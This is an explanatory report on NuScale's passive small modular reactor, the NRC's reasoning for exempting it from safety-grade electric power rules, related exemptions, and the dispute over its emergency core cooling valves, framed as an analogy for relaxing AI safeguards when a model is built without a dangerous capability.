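# Regulatory Relief for Passive Reactor Design: NuScale's Exemptions, Scaled Emergency Planning Zones, and What They Imply for Designed AI Inability

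## What emergency power and evacuation planning protect against, and how passive reactors differ

NuScale Power, an American company, designs small nuclear reactors that cool themselves after an accident by gravity, condensation and the natural circulation of water. Engineers call this approach passive safety. Most US reactor rules were developed for plants that need pumps, and therefore electricity, to stay safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, accepted NuScale's argument that its design does not need the safety-grade electrical supply those rules require. In 2023 the NRC also adopted a rule that lets developers of new designs base the size of the planned evacuation area on the radiation dose an accident could cause. Older plants plan for a standard distance of about 10 miles.

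Both decisions are about which later protections can go if a designer has removed a hazard. AI developers face a similar question. A developer can try to build a model that lacks a dangerous capability, for example by leaving texts about dangerous pathogens out of the training data. If the model lacks the capability because of how the developer built it, that lack is a designed inability. Backup power and evacuation plans are downstream safeguards, which are protections that apply after someone has built a hazard or left it in. For AI, they include misuse filters, access limits, and security against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Safeguard relief is permission or justification to drop or weaken such a protection because the design has reduced the hazard. NuScale had to request relief in writing, rule by rule, and the NRC had to give its reasons in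 writing, which makes the case unusually easy to examine.

### Heat after shutdown

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the radioactive fragments left by fission continue to decay. Some hours after shutdown, this decay heat is still about 1% of full power. For a large reactor, which produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat when running, that is 30 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 40 tonnes of water an hour. If nobody replaces the water or removes the heat in some other way, the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the fuel overheats, and eventually the core melts.

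Conventional plants remove the heat with pumps, most of which run on electricity, normally from the grid. Because a storm or trouble at the plant itself can cut off grid power, the plant also has diesel generators, with backup batteries for valves and instruments. Some plants have pumps that run on the reactor's own steam, but operators generally need battery power to control them. Safety-grade electrical equipment is labeled Class 1E, and manufacturers build and test it to the standard for safety-related systems. "Safety-related" is a legal class that covers the equipment a plant relies on in its design-basis accidents, the ones its designers must show it can withstand.

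Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is the standard example of the whole chain failing. In March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's grid connection, and then a tsunami flooded the diesel generators and much of the battery supply. The three reactors that were running had shut down as they should, but all three of their cores melted, and the authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

Emergency power is meant to keep the core from melting, while evacuation planning assumes that something has gone wrong anyway. A plume of radioactive gas and particles can reach nearby homes within hours, before officials can improvise a response, so the plant's operator and the local authorities decide in advance who raises the alarm, how people hear it and which roads they take. These plans do not depend on predicting the particular accident. They follow a general principle that engineers call defence in depth,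 which is that each layer of protection should still help when the one before it has failed for an unforeseen reason.

### Inside a NuScale module

NuScale sells its reactors as modules that are built in a factory and delivered by truck, train or barge. Each reactor sits inside a steel containment vessel 76 feet (23 metres) tall and 15 feet (4.6 metres) across, according to Power Magazine's *NuScale’s 77-MWe SMR Clears NRC Review, Sets Stage for First Firm Order*.

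The core sits at the bottom of an inner vessel, the reactor pressure vessel. It has 37 fuel assemblies, about half as long as those in commercial plants, and 16 control rod assemblies, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). Water circulates through the core without a pump, even in normal operation. As the core heats the water, it becomes lighter and climbs through the riser, which sits above the core and works like a chimney. Near the top, the water turns and flows down past two steam generators, which are coils of tubing, and heats a separate stream of water inside the tubes. That second stream boils, and its steam drives the turbine. The reactor's own water, now cooler and heavier, sinks through the downcomer, the ring-shaped space between the riser and the vessel wall, and enters the core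 again from below.

A pressurizer, which keeps the reactor's water from boiling, occupies the top of the same vessel. In an ordinary pressurized water reactor, large pipes connect the reactor to separate steam generators and a separate pressurizer. A break in one of those pipes is the classic accident that emergency injection pumps are designed to handle. NuScale's module has no such pipes. Its containment vessel fits closely around the reactor vessel and sits mostly underwater in a below-ground pool that all the plant's modules share. In an accident, the heat goes into this pool.

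Two systems carry decay heat from the reactor to the pool. One, the decay heat removal system, uses the steam generators. Valves cut them off from the turbine and open a path from each one to a heat exchanger in the pool. Steam flows to the heat exchanger, condenses and runs back as water, while the reactor's own coolant stays in its vessel. The system has two of these closed loops, which work independently.

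The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) takes a more drastic step: it opens valves between the reactor vessel and the containment vessel around it. Steam flows out and condenses on the containment vessel's steel wall, which the pool keeps cool. The water collects at the bottom until it is deep enough to flow back into the reactor vessel and through the core. NuScale sized the two vessels so that the water they hold keeps the fuel covered in the accidents it analysed, so the plant needs no pumps to add more.

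The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that these systems together let the plant cope for 72 hours without electric power or operator action. In the safety analysis, the fuel stays cool throughout that period even on the pessimistic assumptions that the plant loses both alternating and direct current and nobody in the control room does anything. The 72-hour limit does not imply that the core would then melt, because decay heat keeps falling and analysts can reasonably count on operators and outside help after three days. Nobody has yet run a NuScale module, so the figure comes from calculations that NuScale checked against experiments, some of them in a test facility that reproduces the whole cooling system. It also depends on the ECCS valves opening and on the water holding enough boron, which absorbs neutrons, to keep the chain reaction from starting again.

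### The US600 and the US460

NuScale has taken two versions of this plant through Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review. The US600 figures below come from the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023). The US460 figures come from the advisory committee's report and the NRC's announcement, *NRC Approves Standard Design for NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025). The plant totals for heat and the decay heat row come from simple arithmetic.

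| | US600 | US460 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heat per module | 160 MW | 250 MW |
| Electricity per module | 50 MW | 77 MW |
| Maximum number of modules | 12 | 6 |
| Heat, full plant | 1,920 MW | 1,500 MW |
| Electricity, full plant | 600 MW | about 460 MW |
| Decay heat per module, at 1% | 1.6 MW | 2.5 MW |
| NRC approval | design certification, 2023 | standard design approval, 2025 |

The US460 has the same basic design as the US600, but each module produces 56% more power. NuScale raised the operating pressure to support the higher power, strengthened the vessels and changed several safety features. Because the passive systems must remove more heat from each module and do so somewhat differently, an argument that held for the US600 does not automatically hold for the US460.

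Even at the higher power, one module makes about a twelfth of the heat of a large reactor. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards counted this as a safety feature in its own right, because a smaller core has less decay heat and less radioactive material. It also noted that the pool would trap some of the radioactive material that escaped from a melted core. These points bear on evacuation planning more than on emergency power. To do without emergency power, a designer has to show that cooling continues when the electricity fails, and relies on passive systems to do so. To justify a smaller evacuation zone, the designer needs evidence of how much radioactive material could escape if the core were damaged anyway, which depends at least as much on the size of the core as on how it is cooled.

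Although each module is small, a full plant of six US460 modules in one pool produces half as much heat as a large reactor. NuScale did its detailed risk assessment for a single module and based its conclusions about several modules on that assessment.

### Who decides, and what an approval allows

The NRC's staff question the applicant, run their own calculations and write up their findings in a safety evaluation report. Up to five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, head the agency and vote on rules and policy. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a body of independent experts, reports to the commissioners. NRC regulations require it to report on the parts of a design application that concern safety. It can make recommendations, and its objections can cause difficulties, but it cannot grant or refuse an approval.

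The US460 was approved quickly. ACRS focused its review on what had changed since the US600 and recommended approval on 21 May 2025. It wrote one letter, compared with 28 for the earlier design. The NRC staff issued their final safety evaluation a week later, and a division director on the staff signed the approval on 29 May, according to the agency's notice *NuScale Power, LLC; NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor; Standard Design Approval* (2025).

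That document is a standard design approval, a finding by the agency's staff that the design meets the applicable safety requirements. A company applying to build a plant can cite it, but Power Magazine explained that issues the staff settled in such an approval can come up again at later licensing steps.

A design certification has more legal force because it is a regulation. For the US600, the NRC published a draft, took public comments for 105 days and then wrote the design into the Code of Federal Regulations. The rule took effect in February 2023, about six years after NuScale applied. A certification lasts 15 years and settles most design questions for anyone who uses it. It can also include exemptions from particular rules, so a future builder doesn't have to request them again. However, the NRC left three matters open in the US600 rule because it lacked information, including whether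 the steam generator tubes would stay intact when the flow of water inside them oscillated.

To build a reactor, a company needs permission for a particular site, which neither document gives. It can get a construction permit first and an operating licence later, or apply for a combined licence that covers both.

### NuScale's projects in late 2026

No NuScale plant exists yet, and none in the United States has a licence or is under construction. The company came closest with the Carbon Free Power Project, a plan with a group of public utilities, Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, to have six modules running at the Idaho National Laboratory by 2029. *Doosan to manufacture upper reactor vessel for NuScale SMR* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that NuScale and the Utah group agreed in November 2023 to end the project. Some of the utilities had already pulled out over rising costs. NuScale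 had designed the US460 largely for this customer.

NuScale's main American prospect is now the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. ENTRA1 Energy, which holds the exclusive rights to sell NuScale's plants, has signed an agreement with TVA to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of NuScale capacity at six plants, according to World Nuclear News' *ENTRA1 teams up with Sargent & Lundy for SMR deployment* (2026). The agreement falls short of an order. On NuScale's earnings call in November, executives would not give a date for a contract under which TVA would buy the electricity, and said that even such a contract would not itself be a sale of modules (Jones, 2026, *What NuScale Power (SMR) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). NuScale was still preparing to support an application for a combined licence. It has meanwhile ordered the upper part of a reactor vessel from the South Korean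 manufacturer Doosan Enerbility.

Romania looked further along at the start of the year. In February, shareholders of Nuclearelectrica, the state-owned nuclear operator, approved a final investment decision for six 77-megawatt modules on the site of a former coal plant at Doicești, World Nuclear News reported in *Final Investment Decision taken for Romanian SMR project* (2026). By July the company wanted to consider other makers' reactors too, but the ministry refused, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclearelectrica's proposal to review SMR options rejected by ministry* (2026). By October more than 80% of the conditions attached to the decision had not been met, and Nuclearelectrica proposed cutting spending to a minimum, Ilie (2026) reported in *Construirea reactoarelor de la Doicești, sub semnul întrebării*. On the November call, NuScale's chief executive, John Hopkins, said he had asked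 the new Romanian government for a meeting, but he gave no timetable.

Other companies have moved ahead of NuScale in the United States. TerraPower has a construction permit for a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and broke ground in spring 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *두산에너빌리티, 테라파워 '나트륨' 핵심 기자재 수주*. In September the NRC issued a construction permit for a small GE Vernova Hitachi reactor at TVA's Clinch River site, World Nuclear News reported in *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026). X-energy's gas-cooled plant in Texas received a construction permit in November. The plant's developers expect its fuel to justify a 400-metre emergency planning zone, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), but they will need a separate operating licence before they can load fuel.

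## Showing that a rule's purpose is met without the equipment it requires

The NRC's minimum requirements for water-cooled power reactors are the General Design Criteria (GDC), a numbered list in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50). The NRC accepts that some designs may not need to meet every criterion, but the designer must identify and justify each departure. NuScale's best-known departure is from GDC 17, which covers electric power.

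### The rules on electric power

GDC 17 requires a plant to have an onsite power system and an offsite one, each sufficient without the other. During faults likely to happen at least once in a plant's life, which the NRC calls anticipated operational occurrences, each system must be able to supply enough power to keep the fuel and the reactor coolant pressure boundary (the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's water) within their design limits. In rarer and more serious accidents, each must be able to supply enough to keep the core cooled, the containment intact and other vital functions working.

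The onsite power system, including its batteries, must tolerate a single failure, so designers show that it is sufficient even if any one part fails when the plant needs it. Offsite power must come from the grid over two physically independent circuits. The circuits can share a switchyard and a strip of land, but the designer must make it as unlikely as practical that both fail at once. One of them must be available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident. The designer must also limit the chance that losing the plant's own generator, the grid or the onsite supply brings down another source.

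GDC 18 adds that staff must be able to inspect and test all this equipment. This includes checking individual relays and switches and running the full sequence that moves the plant from one power source to another.

Six more criteria each require a safety system that can work on onsite power alone and on offsite power alone. The systems replace coolant lost through small leaks (GDC 33), remove decay heat (GDC 34), cool the core in an emergency (GDC 35), cool the containment (GDC 38), clean the air inside it (GDC 41) and carry heat away to a final heat sink (GDC 44). Under every criterion except GDC 33, the system must also be able to perform its function despite a single failure.

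An exemption from GDC 17 alone would therefore have helped NuScale very little. The company would not have had to build the two supplies, but it would still have had to show that six systems could run on either one. NuScale asked for relief from GDC 17, GDC 18 and the six power clauses together, and described the additional requests as conforming changes.

### The four findings behind an exemption

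Under 10 CFR 50.12, the NRC can exempt an applicant from a rule if the law authorises the exemption, it poses no undue risk to public health and safety, and it is consistent with the common defence and security. At least one of six special circumstances must also apply. NuScale relied on the one that covers cases where applying the rule would not serve its underlying purpose or is not necessary to achieve it.

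The NRC's *Electric Power*, a chapter of the staff's 2025 safety evaluation, applies this test to the US460. It finds that granting an exemption breaks neither the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 nor the NRC's regulations, because those regulations allow exemptions that meet the criteria. Few requests are likely to fail at this legal step, because it mainly stops the agency from waiving something that Congress required.

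On public health and safety, the staff found that the exemptions would not change the consequences of any design-basis event or create new ways for an accident to start. Their reason was that the design does not rely on electric power for any of the functions GDC 17 protects. On defence and security, they found that the exemptions do not affect the plant's security equipment, including the separate security power system.

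To establish the special circumstance, the staff had to say what each rule is for. They wrote that GDC 17 is meant to ensure sufficient power for safety functions. GDC 18 exists so that people can inspect and test the systems GDC 17 requires, and the six power clauses exist so that each safety function survives the loss of a power source. If no safety function uses electricity, none of them needs power, so the plant has no safety-grade supply to test and no power source whose loss would affect a safety function. The staff concluded that the design meets the purpose of all these rules without the equipment they require.

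The four-part test is less demanding than it looks, because the findings on undue risk and on special circumstances both depend on the premise that nothing important needs electricity. If that premise is wrong, both findings fail. The staff also ended their discussion by writing that the design meets the rules' purpose because its power systems are not Class 1E. This reverses the reasoning, since a designer may leave power systems out of Class 1E only after showing that no safety function depends on them.

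Whether a design meets a rule's purpose also depends a good deal on how broadly one describes that purpose. If GDC 17 is meant to supply power to whatever needs it, a design that needs no power easily meets that purpose. A critic could say that the rule is also meant to give operators a dependable source of energy for accidents nobody foresaw. The staff did not list this second purpose, and NuScale's argument does less to address it.

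The US460 evaluation, as written, also contradicts itself about important-to-safety functions. GDC 17 covers equipment that is "important to safety", a wider class than safety-related equipment. In discussing special circumstances, the staff wrote that the US460 relies on power for neither safety-related nor important-to-safety functions. Two pages earlier, they had written that EDAS, the plant's battery-backed direct current supply, performs an important-to-safety function because it helps keep the fuel within its design limits. In practice, the staff dealt with this by accepting EDAS as non-safety-related equipment while relying on higher quality standards and controls on its availability.

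### How NuScale argued that no safety function needs electricity

NuScale had settled the method for proving its central premise years earlier. A company can ask the NRC to approve a method in advance by submitting a topical report. NuScale submitted one on the classification of electrical systems in October 2015, more than a year before it applied for certification of the US600, and the NRC approved it in December 2017. *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (Bergman, 2018) contains both the report and the NRC staff's evaluation of it.

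NuScale's argument starts from the legal definition of safety-related equipment, which lists three functions: keeping the coolant boundary intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, and preventing or limiting serious releases. Both this definition and the one for Class 1E depend on what the equipment does, so NuScale proposed checking whether the plant needs electricity to achieve and maintain each safety function. If any function needs it, the system that supplies the electricity, or at least the relevant part of that system, is Class 1E. If none does, the plant has no Class 1E power supply.

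In many conventional reactors, the electric coils that hold the control rods above the core run on ordinary power, because the rods fall in when the power fails. NuScale argued that its whole plant works this way.

In 1994 the NRC's commissioners had already accepted that passive plants could use ordinary alternating current systems, provided that the designers assessed how much those systems mattered to risk. On this basis, the standby generators in Westinghouse's AP1000, a large passive reactor, are not Class 1E. The reactor still needs Class 1E batteries, and inverters to turn their output into alternating current. NuScale wanted to use batteries that were not Class 1E either.

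To use the method, a design has to meet a set of "conditions of applicability". The central one is that the plant achieves and maintains its safety functions for at least 72 hours with no alternating current, no direct current and no operator action. NuScale took the 72 hours from existing NRC policy and from the power industry's own requirements for passive plants. The staff checked that the conditions covered each function they considered essential:

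- shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down
- cooling the core
- protecting the coolant boundary
- isolating the containment and keeping it intact
- controlling radioactive material

Other conditions concern the spent fuel pool, the control room, and ventilation and cooling in the plant's buildings. NuScale withheld most of the wording from the public version as proprietary, so an outsider can see which functions the company had to address, but often not the precise standard it had to meet.

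A further group of conditions covers electricity that operators would want but the reactor can do without. NRC guidance calls for Class 1E power for three kinds of instrument readings after an accident: those operators need in order to take a required manual action, those that show whether the safety functions are working, and those that show whether a barrier such as the fuel cladding has failed or might fail. NuScale planned a design with no required manual actions, and therefore no readings of the first kind. For the other two kinds, it offered a "highly reliable" battery system that would not be Class 1E.

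The proposed batteries were a sealed lead-acid type that large US plants had not used for onsite power, and the staff worried that heat, repeated discharge or overcharging could suddenly shorten their life. NuScale committed to industry standards for installing, testing and monitoring them. It also calculated that its system would be more reliable than a typical Class 1E one. When the staff asked, NuScale confirmed that the calculation allowed for a single event disabling both batteries in a pair. The staff accepted the system as substantially equal in reliability to a Class 1E design. At least on paper, the system therefore kept much of the protection of a Class 1E design without being legally classified as one.

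The staff then added five conditions of their own. An applicant using the report had to:

- describe a quality assurance programme that meets or exceeds the NRC's guidance for station blackout, the loss of all alternating current
- confirm that the batteries, and the structures around them, meet the NRC's highest earthquake category
- demonstrate that no design-basis event requires operator action to keep the safety functions working
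- show that an anticipated fault combined with an opening of the ECCS valves is not expected during a module's lifetime
- demonstrate safe shutdown without electricity, using only safety-related equipment and with a margin for stuck control rods, or justify a less strict standard

The ECCS condition came out of a disagreement over one of NuScale's worked examples, in which a fairly ordinary fault ended with the cooling valves open and reactor water flowing into the containment. The staff asked why this did not count as losing a barrier against radioactive release. NuScale replied that opening a valve is different from breaking a component, and that existing reactors also release coolant through valves. The staff did not accept the comparison, because in NuScale's design the discharge can raise the containment's pressure considerably, and the plant then depends on that same containment to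 collect the water and return it to the core. The staff did not want a plant to rely on this for faults it should expect. The shutdown condition addressed the lack of any numerical analysis in NuScale's examples showing that the reactor would stay shut down, an issue for which NuScale later needed a separate exemption from GDC 27.

NuScale wrote the method for passive reactors in general. In July 2017 ACRS advised that the method was acceptable only for NuScale's plant, and the staff agreed. Any other designer using it has to submit reasons why it applies. Even for NuScale, the staff approved the concepts but did not decide whether a specific design met the conditions.

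Public accounts were less careful than the NRC staff's finding, which was that Class 1E power would be unnecessary if the final design met every condition. NuScale Power's *US NRC approves key safety aspect to NuScale's advanced reactor design* announced that the NRC had found the company's approach "eliminates the need for class 1E power". The headline of World Nuclear News' *NRC agrees NuScale SMR needs no back-up power* went further, since NuScale's designs do include backup power.

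### What NuScale could leave out and what it kept

The 2023 US600 certification granted the exemption from GDC 17, subject to the conditions in the 2017 approval. Neither the US600 nor the US460 has any Class 1E power supply, so neither has the safety-grade emergency diesel generators that an ordinary plant has.

The US460's grid connection is optional. The plant can supply a transmission grid, a microgrid or a single dedicated customer, and it can start up and run in isolation. One turbine generator can meet the maximum expected alternating current needs of all six modules. The NRC staff required no inspections or tests of the offsite power system before startup and attached no technical specifications to it, so the operating rules in a plant's licence would set no limits for it.

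The staff found that several other NRC criteria do not apply to the US460's offsite power system, because it performs no important-to-safety function. These criteria cover withstanding natural phenomena, protecting equipment from flying debris and similar hazards, and sharing equipment safely between reactors. The staff also accepted that an applicant would not need a testing programme for the cables that bring offsite power in. One classification decision can therefore remove several protections without the applicant having to argue about each one. Anyone judging such a request should list these consequences before agreeing to the classification.

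NuScale still has to provide a good deal of electrical equipment. The US460 has ordinary alternating and direct current systems for normal operation, backup diesel generators that are not Class 1E, and EDAS. The 2017 method covers only power supplies, not the instruments and controls that shut the reactor down and start the passive cooling, and some of those remain Class 1E. The design must also cope with a station blackout, which it does through the same 72 hours of automatic safe shutdown.

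The staff also reviewed the remaining power systems to verify that their failure could not prevent a safe shutdown or cause an unacceptable release. Unnecessary equipment can still do harm, and a supply that delivers the wrong voltage, for example, may be worse than one that stops. NuScale Power wrote in the US460's safety analysis report that no loss of voltage, degraded voltage or other disturbance on the alternating current systems adversely affects safe shutdown.

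### Holtec's narrower request

The SMR-300, designed by another American company, Holtec International, also cools itself passively after an accident, but it needs electricity to start the process. In January 2024, Holtec's subsidiary SMR, LLC set out its planned exemption request in *Proposed GDC 17 Exemption*. Safety-grade batteries and a small safety-grade 120-volt alternating current network would move the valves once. After that, natural circulation and heat conduction would keep the core cool and the containment intact without further power.

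Holtec therefore asked for relief only from the requirement for offsite power. Its proposed version of GDC 17 deletes the requirement for two grid circuits but still requires an onsite supply that is independent, redundant and testable and can tolerate a single failure. In the six related criteria, Holtec proposed deleting only the words about running on offsite power. The plant would also have standby diesel generators that are not Class 1E.

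The two requests differ because the reactors respond differently when the batteries fail. In NuScale's design, losing direct current can itself open the ECCS valves and begin the cooling, whereas in Holtec's, losing all safety-grade power would leave the valves where they were. Both companies can correctly call their reactors passive, so that label is of little use in deciding how much relief a design deserves. A reviewer needs to know which actions still require power, and for how long.

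At a public meeting on Holtec's plan in February 2024, the NRC staff asked how the SMR-300 differed from a typical large reactor for this purpose, according to the NRC's *Summary of the February 7, 2024, Observation Preapplication Public Meeting*. They noted that the NRC usually treats offsite power as important to safety, and that people consider it inherently more reliable than onsite power. Holtec answered that a typical large reactor's active systems require power, while the SMR-300's passive systems need only a one-time actuation, so the SMR-300 relies less on a redundant offsite source.

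The staff also singled out GDC 33, which covers replacing lost coolant. A reactor needs replacement water in normal operation as well as in accidents, and conventional plants usually rely on offsite power to supply it. An argument about passive cooling after an accident does not automatically cover that need. NuScale had submitted a separate request on GDC 33, and the staff referred Holtec to the staff's evaluation of that request. The staff made no decision at the meeting.

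Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, took a similar view in its early assessment of the SMR-300. It thought the design might not need standby generators of the top safety class, because the passive systems need only direct current to start. ONR expected to assess the design further as it matured.

### Conditions and unfinished business

When the NRC staff approved NuScale's US460 design, they found that an exemption "would be justified and could be issued" to a company that applies for a combined licence using the design, but they did not issue one. The applicant must request the exemption itself, show that it applies to its plant, and support it properly. It can use NuScale's reasons if it has made no design change that is material to them; otherwise, it must provide an adequate basis of its own. For example, if a builder replaced a valve that opens when power fails with one that needs power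 to open, the argument for going without Class 1E power would no longer hold.

The 2017 approval has a similar limit. If the NRC changes its criteria or regulations in a way that undermines the approval, NuScale or the company using the report has to revise the report or justify relying on it.

The US600 exemptions are firmer because they are part of a regulation. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left three matters open. A licence applicant will have to supply the missing work on them, and the certification does not prevent the NRC from examining them again.

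One gap concerns the shielding wall between the reactor modules and a gallery for steam pipes. NuScale had calculated radiation doses as if the wall were solid, but large steam, water and ventilation lines pass through it. The NRC could not confirm that workers' doses would stay within the limits in the application.

Another concerns a system that samples gas from the containment after an accident to check for an explosive mixture. The sampling loop runs outside the containment and might leak. If it did, someone would have to go to a valve and close it by hand, and nobody had calculated the radiation level there. An applicant can resolve this by showing either that the leak would not cause excessive doses or that someone could safely close the valve.

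The third gap bears most directly on passive cooling. Water boiling inside the steam generator tubes can surge back and forth, an effect called density wave oscillation. NuScale fitted a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube to control it. In an early version of the application, the company wrote that the restrictors would preclude the oscillations. In the next version it wrote that the restrictors would reduce the oscillations to acceptable limits, and in a later one only that they would reduce the potential for oscillations. Parts of the staff's evaluation relied on the earlier, stronger statements. The staff noticed the gaps after issuing an advanced version of that evaluation.

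NuScale's tests had covered only steady forward flow, and the company had not validated its computer model for oscillating or reversing flow. The NRC was concerned that a broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once, a case missing from NuScale's accident analysis. Such damage could disrupt the natural circulation of the reactor's water and interfere with both passive cooling systems.

The NRC certified the design anyway because it considered each issue narrow enough for a later applicant to resolve without a demonstrable effect on safety or standardisation. That may be reasonable for the shielding wall. It seems less reasonable for the tubes, because NuScale's argument that it doesn't need safety-grade power depends on passive cooling, and the NRC made the power exemption final before it had complete evidence on a component that could disrupt that cooling. As a safeguard, applicants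 must address the issue before they can get a licence for a US600 plant.

### Exemptions that passive cooling did not earn

The US600 application contained 17 requests for exemptions or alternative rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted all of them. Several requests had little to do with cooling, so the total doesn't measure how much passive safety had achieved. NuScale Power's later list, *NuScale US460 Plant Standard Design Approval Application, Exemptions* (2025), keeps most of the same requests and adds two on the fracture of vessel steel. The table gives the main examples of each kind.

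| Requirement | Feature that NuScale relied on | Design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Passive cooling** | | |
| Electric power and its testing (GDC 17, 18 and related clauses) | No safety-related function needs electricity | Both |
| System to replace leaked coolant (GDC 33) | The containment collects the water and returns it to the core | Both |
| Emergency power for pressurizer heaters | Passive cooling works without the heaters | Both |
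| Tests of the containment cooling system (GDC 40) | Heat passes through the steel wall into the pool | Both |
| **Other features** | | |
| Leak tests of the whole containment (GDC 52) | The containment is a pressure vessel that staff can inspect all over | Both |
| Fuel cladding material (10 CFR 50.46) | The cladding is an alloy that the rule does not name | Both |
| Fracture of vessel steel (10 CFR 50.60 and 50.61) | The lower reactor vessel is a stainless steel that radiation embrittles less | US460 |

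NuScale used other evidence to meet the purpose of the periodic containment leak test. Ordinary containments are large buildings, and their operators periodically pressurise the whole structure to look for unknown leaks. NuScale's containment is a steel vessel that also must not leak, so the company could not argue that the test's purpose no longer applied. It proposed that the manufacturer fill the vessel with water at its design pressure before service and accept no visible leakage. Inspectors could later examine every part of the vessel, inside and out, and operators would keep testing the valves and openings at each refuelling. The NRC accepted these measures as a substitute for the whole-vessel test.

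Control room staffing is harder to place in either group. The standard rule does not provide for more than two reactors run from one control room, and it requires an operator at the controls for each reactor with fuel in it. NuScale wanted six licensed operators for up to twelve modules. *NuScale Standard Plant Design Certification Application, Exemptions* (NuScale Power, 2018) treats this as a request for a new rule rather than an ordinary exemption, and the NRC wrote a staffing table for the US600 into the certification. Passive cooling supports NuScale's request because it leaves operators with fewer urgent tasks after an accident. But it does not show that six people can keep track of twelve reactors, so the NRC assessed the staffing plan separately.

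## Checking what the passive system still depends on: the emergency core cooling valves

NuScale's argument for leaving out Class 1E power looks strongest for the emergency core cooling system, because its valves open when the electricity fails. But this also means that the plant needs electricity to keep them shut, which matters because opening them at full reactor pressure is itself an accident.

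### How the valves work

The US600 has five main ECCS valves on the reactor vessel. Three vent valves let steam out into the containment vessel, and two recirculation valves let the condensed water back in. NRC staff described the mechanism in SECY-19-0036, *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (2019), a policy paper for the agency's commissioners.

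Pressure inside the reactor pushes each main valve towards its open position, but a small chamber of pressurised water holds it shut. A drain line runs from this chamber into the containment vessel, and a trip valve blocks the line while current flows through its coil. If the protection system cuts the current or the supply fails, the trip valve opens, the chamber drains and the reactor's pressure opens the main valve. The main valves can also open unaided once the pressure difference between the reactor and containment vessels is small enough. NuScale (2020) analysed slow coolant leaks inside a module in an unusually cold pool and expected this to happen within about 20 hours.

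The drain line also contains the inadvertent actuation block, a small spring-loaded valve that is normally open. If the trip valve opens while the reactor is at high pressure, the pressure difference forces the block shut against its spring. The chamber can't drain, so the main valve stays closed. When the pressure difference falls below a threshold, the spring reopens the block and the main valve opens.

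Without the block, a loss of power at full pressure would send hot reactor water and steam into the containment vessel. The pressure there would rise sharply, and the reactor would lose water quickly. As the pressure around the fuel fell rapidly, water could boil so violently that a film of steam covered the fuel rods. Steam carries heat away poorly, so the metal cladding could overheat even though the core was still under water.

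Because NuScale's design has no safety-grade electrical supply, it depends heavily on the blocks, which are five small valves of a new kind. Safety analysts may not count on helpful equipment that is not safety-related, so NuScale's accident analyses assumed that the direct current supply had failed at the outset. On that assumption, the trip valves open at the start of an accident and the blocks have to act at once. The NRC staff found that most design-basis events could challenge all five.

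### Whether the analysis had to assume that a block fails

NRC rules require a designer to show that emergency cooling still works after the most damaging single failure of its equipment. This single-failure criterion is meant to make designers build in redundancy. NuScale's analysis did not assume that a block could fail to close. The staff asked NuScale to justify this in May 2017, two months after accepting the US600 application for review, and the argument lasted two years.

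The most severe event in NuScale's analysis began with one main valve opening by mistake at high pressure. The blocks on the other four main valves then had to close before those valves moved. If one block failed, two main valves would be open at high pressure. The staff ran their own calculations and found that in that case the fuel might exceed its thermal limits, which indicates possible fuel failure, and peak containment pressure would rise.

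NuScale replied that the core would not be damaged even then. Both statements could be true, because the two sides used different standards. NuScale relied on its risk assessment, which counts core damage only when the cladding exceeds 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). The staff applied the fuel design limits, which allow no fuel damage in events expected during a plant's life. NuScale itself had classified the unintended opening of a main valve as such an event.

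Much of the dispute concerned the words "active" and "passive". Under a 1977 staff policy, designers assume a single active failure when they analyse the first phase of emergency cooling. A component fails actively if it doesn't move when it should, or moves when it shouldn't. The policy made an exception for the simple check valve, a flap that the flow pushes shut. Check valves move, but the staff treated their failure as passive because the industry had so much experience with them. In 1994 the commissioners approved a stricter approach for passive plants, where weaker forces drive the valves. Designers of those plants had to treat check valves as active unless they could show that the valves were highly reliable.

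NuScale argued that its block should be classified with the check valves. It pointed out that the 1977 policy does not require reliability data and said a qualitative comparison with other valves was enough. In its view, the 1994 change concerned valves moved by only a small pressure difference, whereas a large one forces the block shut. NuScale also cited an NRC appeal panel that had treated the reclosing of safety valves at two Exelon plants as a passive function, and it compared the block with the pilot valves on steam relief valves in boiling water reactors.

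The staff answered that nobody had operated a block of this kind in a reactor and that NuScale had done little testing of it. Hot borated water might flash to steam inside the block. The block had to close fast and seal completely on the first attempt, but its spring resisted the pressure that was supposed to close it. The comparisons did not help NuScale much, because the Exelon panel had considerable test and operating data, and the pilot valves work in steam, have more time to act and normally start closed.

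The staff gave the commissioners three options:

- consider how often the block would have to act, as well as how reliably it acts
- treat the block as an active part and have NuScale analyse its failure, change the design or seek an exemption
- accept NuScale's request and leave the block's failure out of the analysis

They recommended the first two. Many of the staff involved thought the third would weaken defence in depth, although they still expected the design to meet the NRC's overall goals for core damage and large releases. As an example of the first, they suggested that NuScale show that its direct current supply was highly reliable. If the power rarely failed, the trip valves would rarely open by accident and the blocks would seldom have to act. NuScale liked this less than the alternatives because it might disrupt its licensing case for the power supply.

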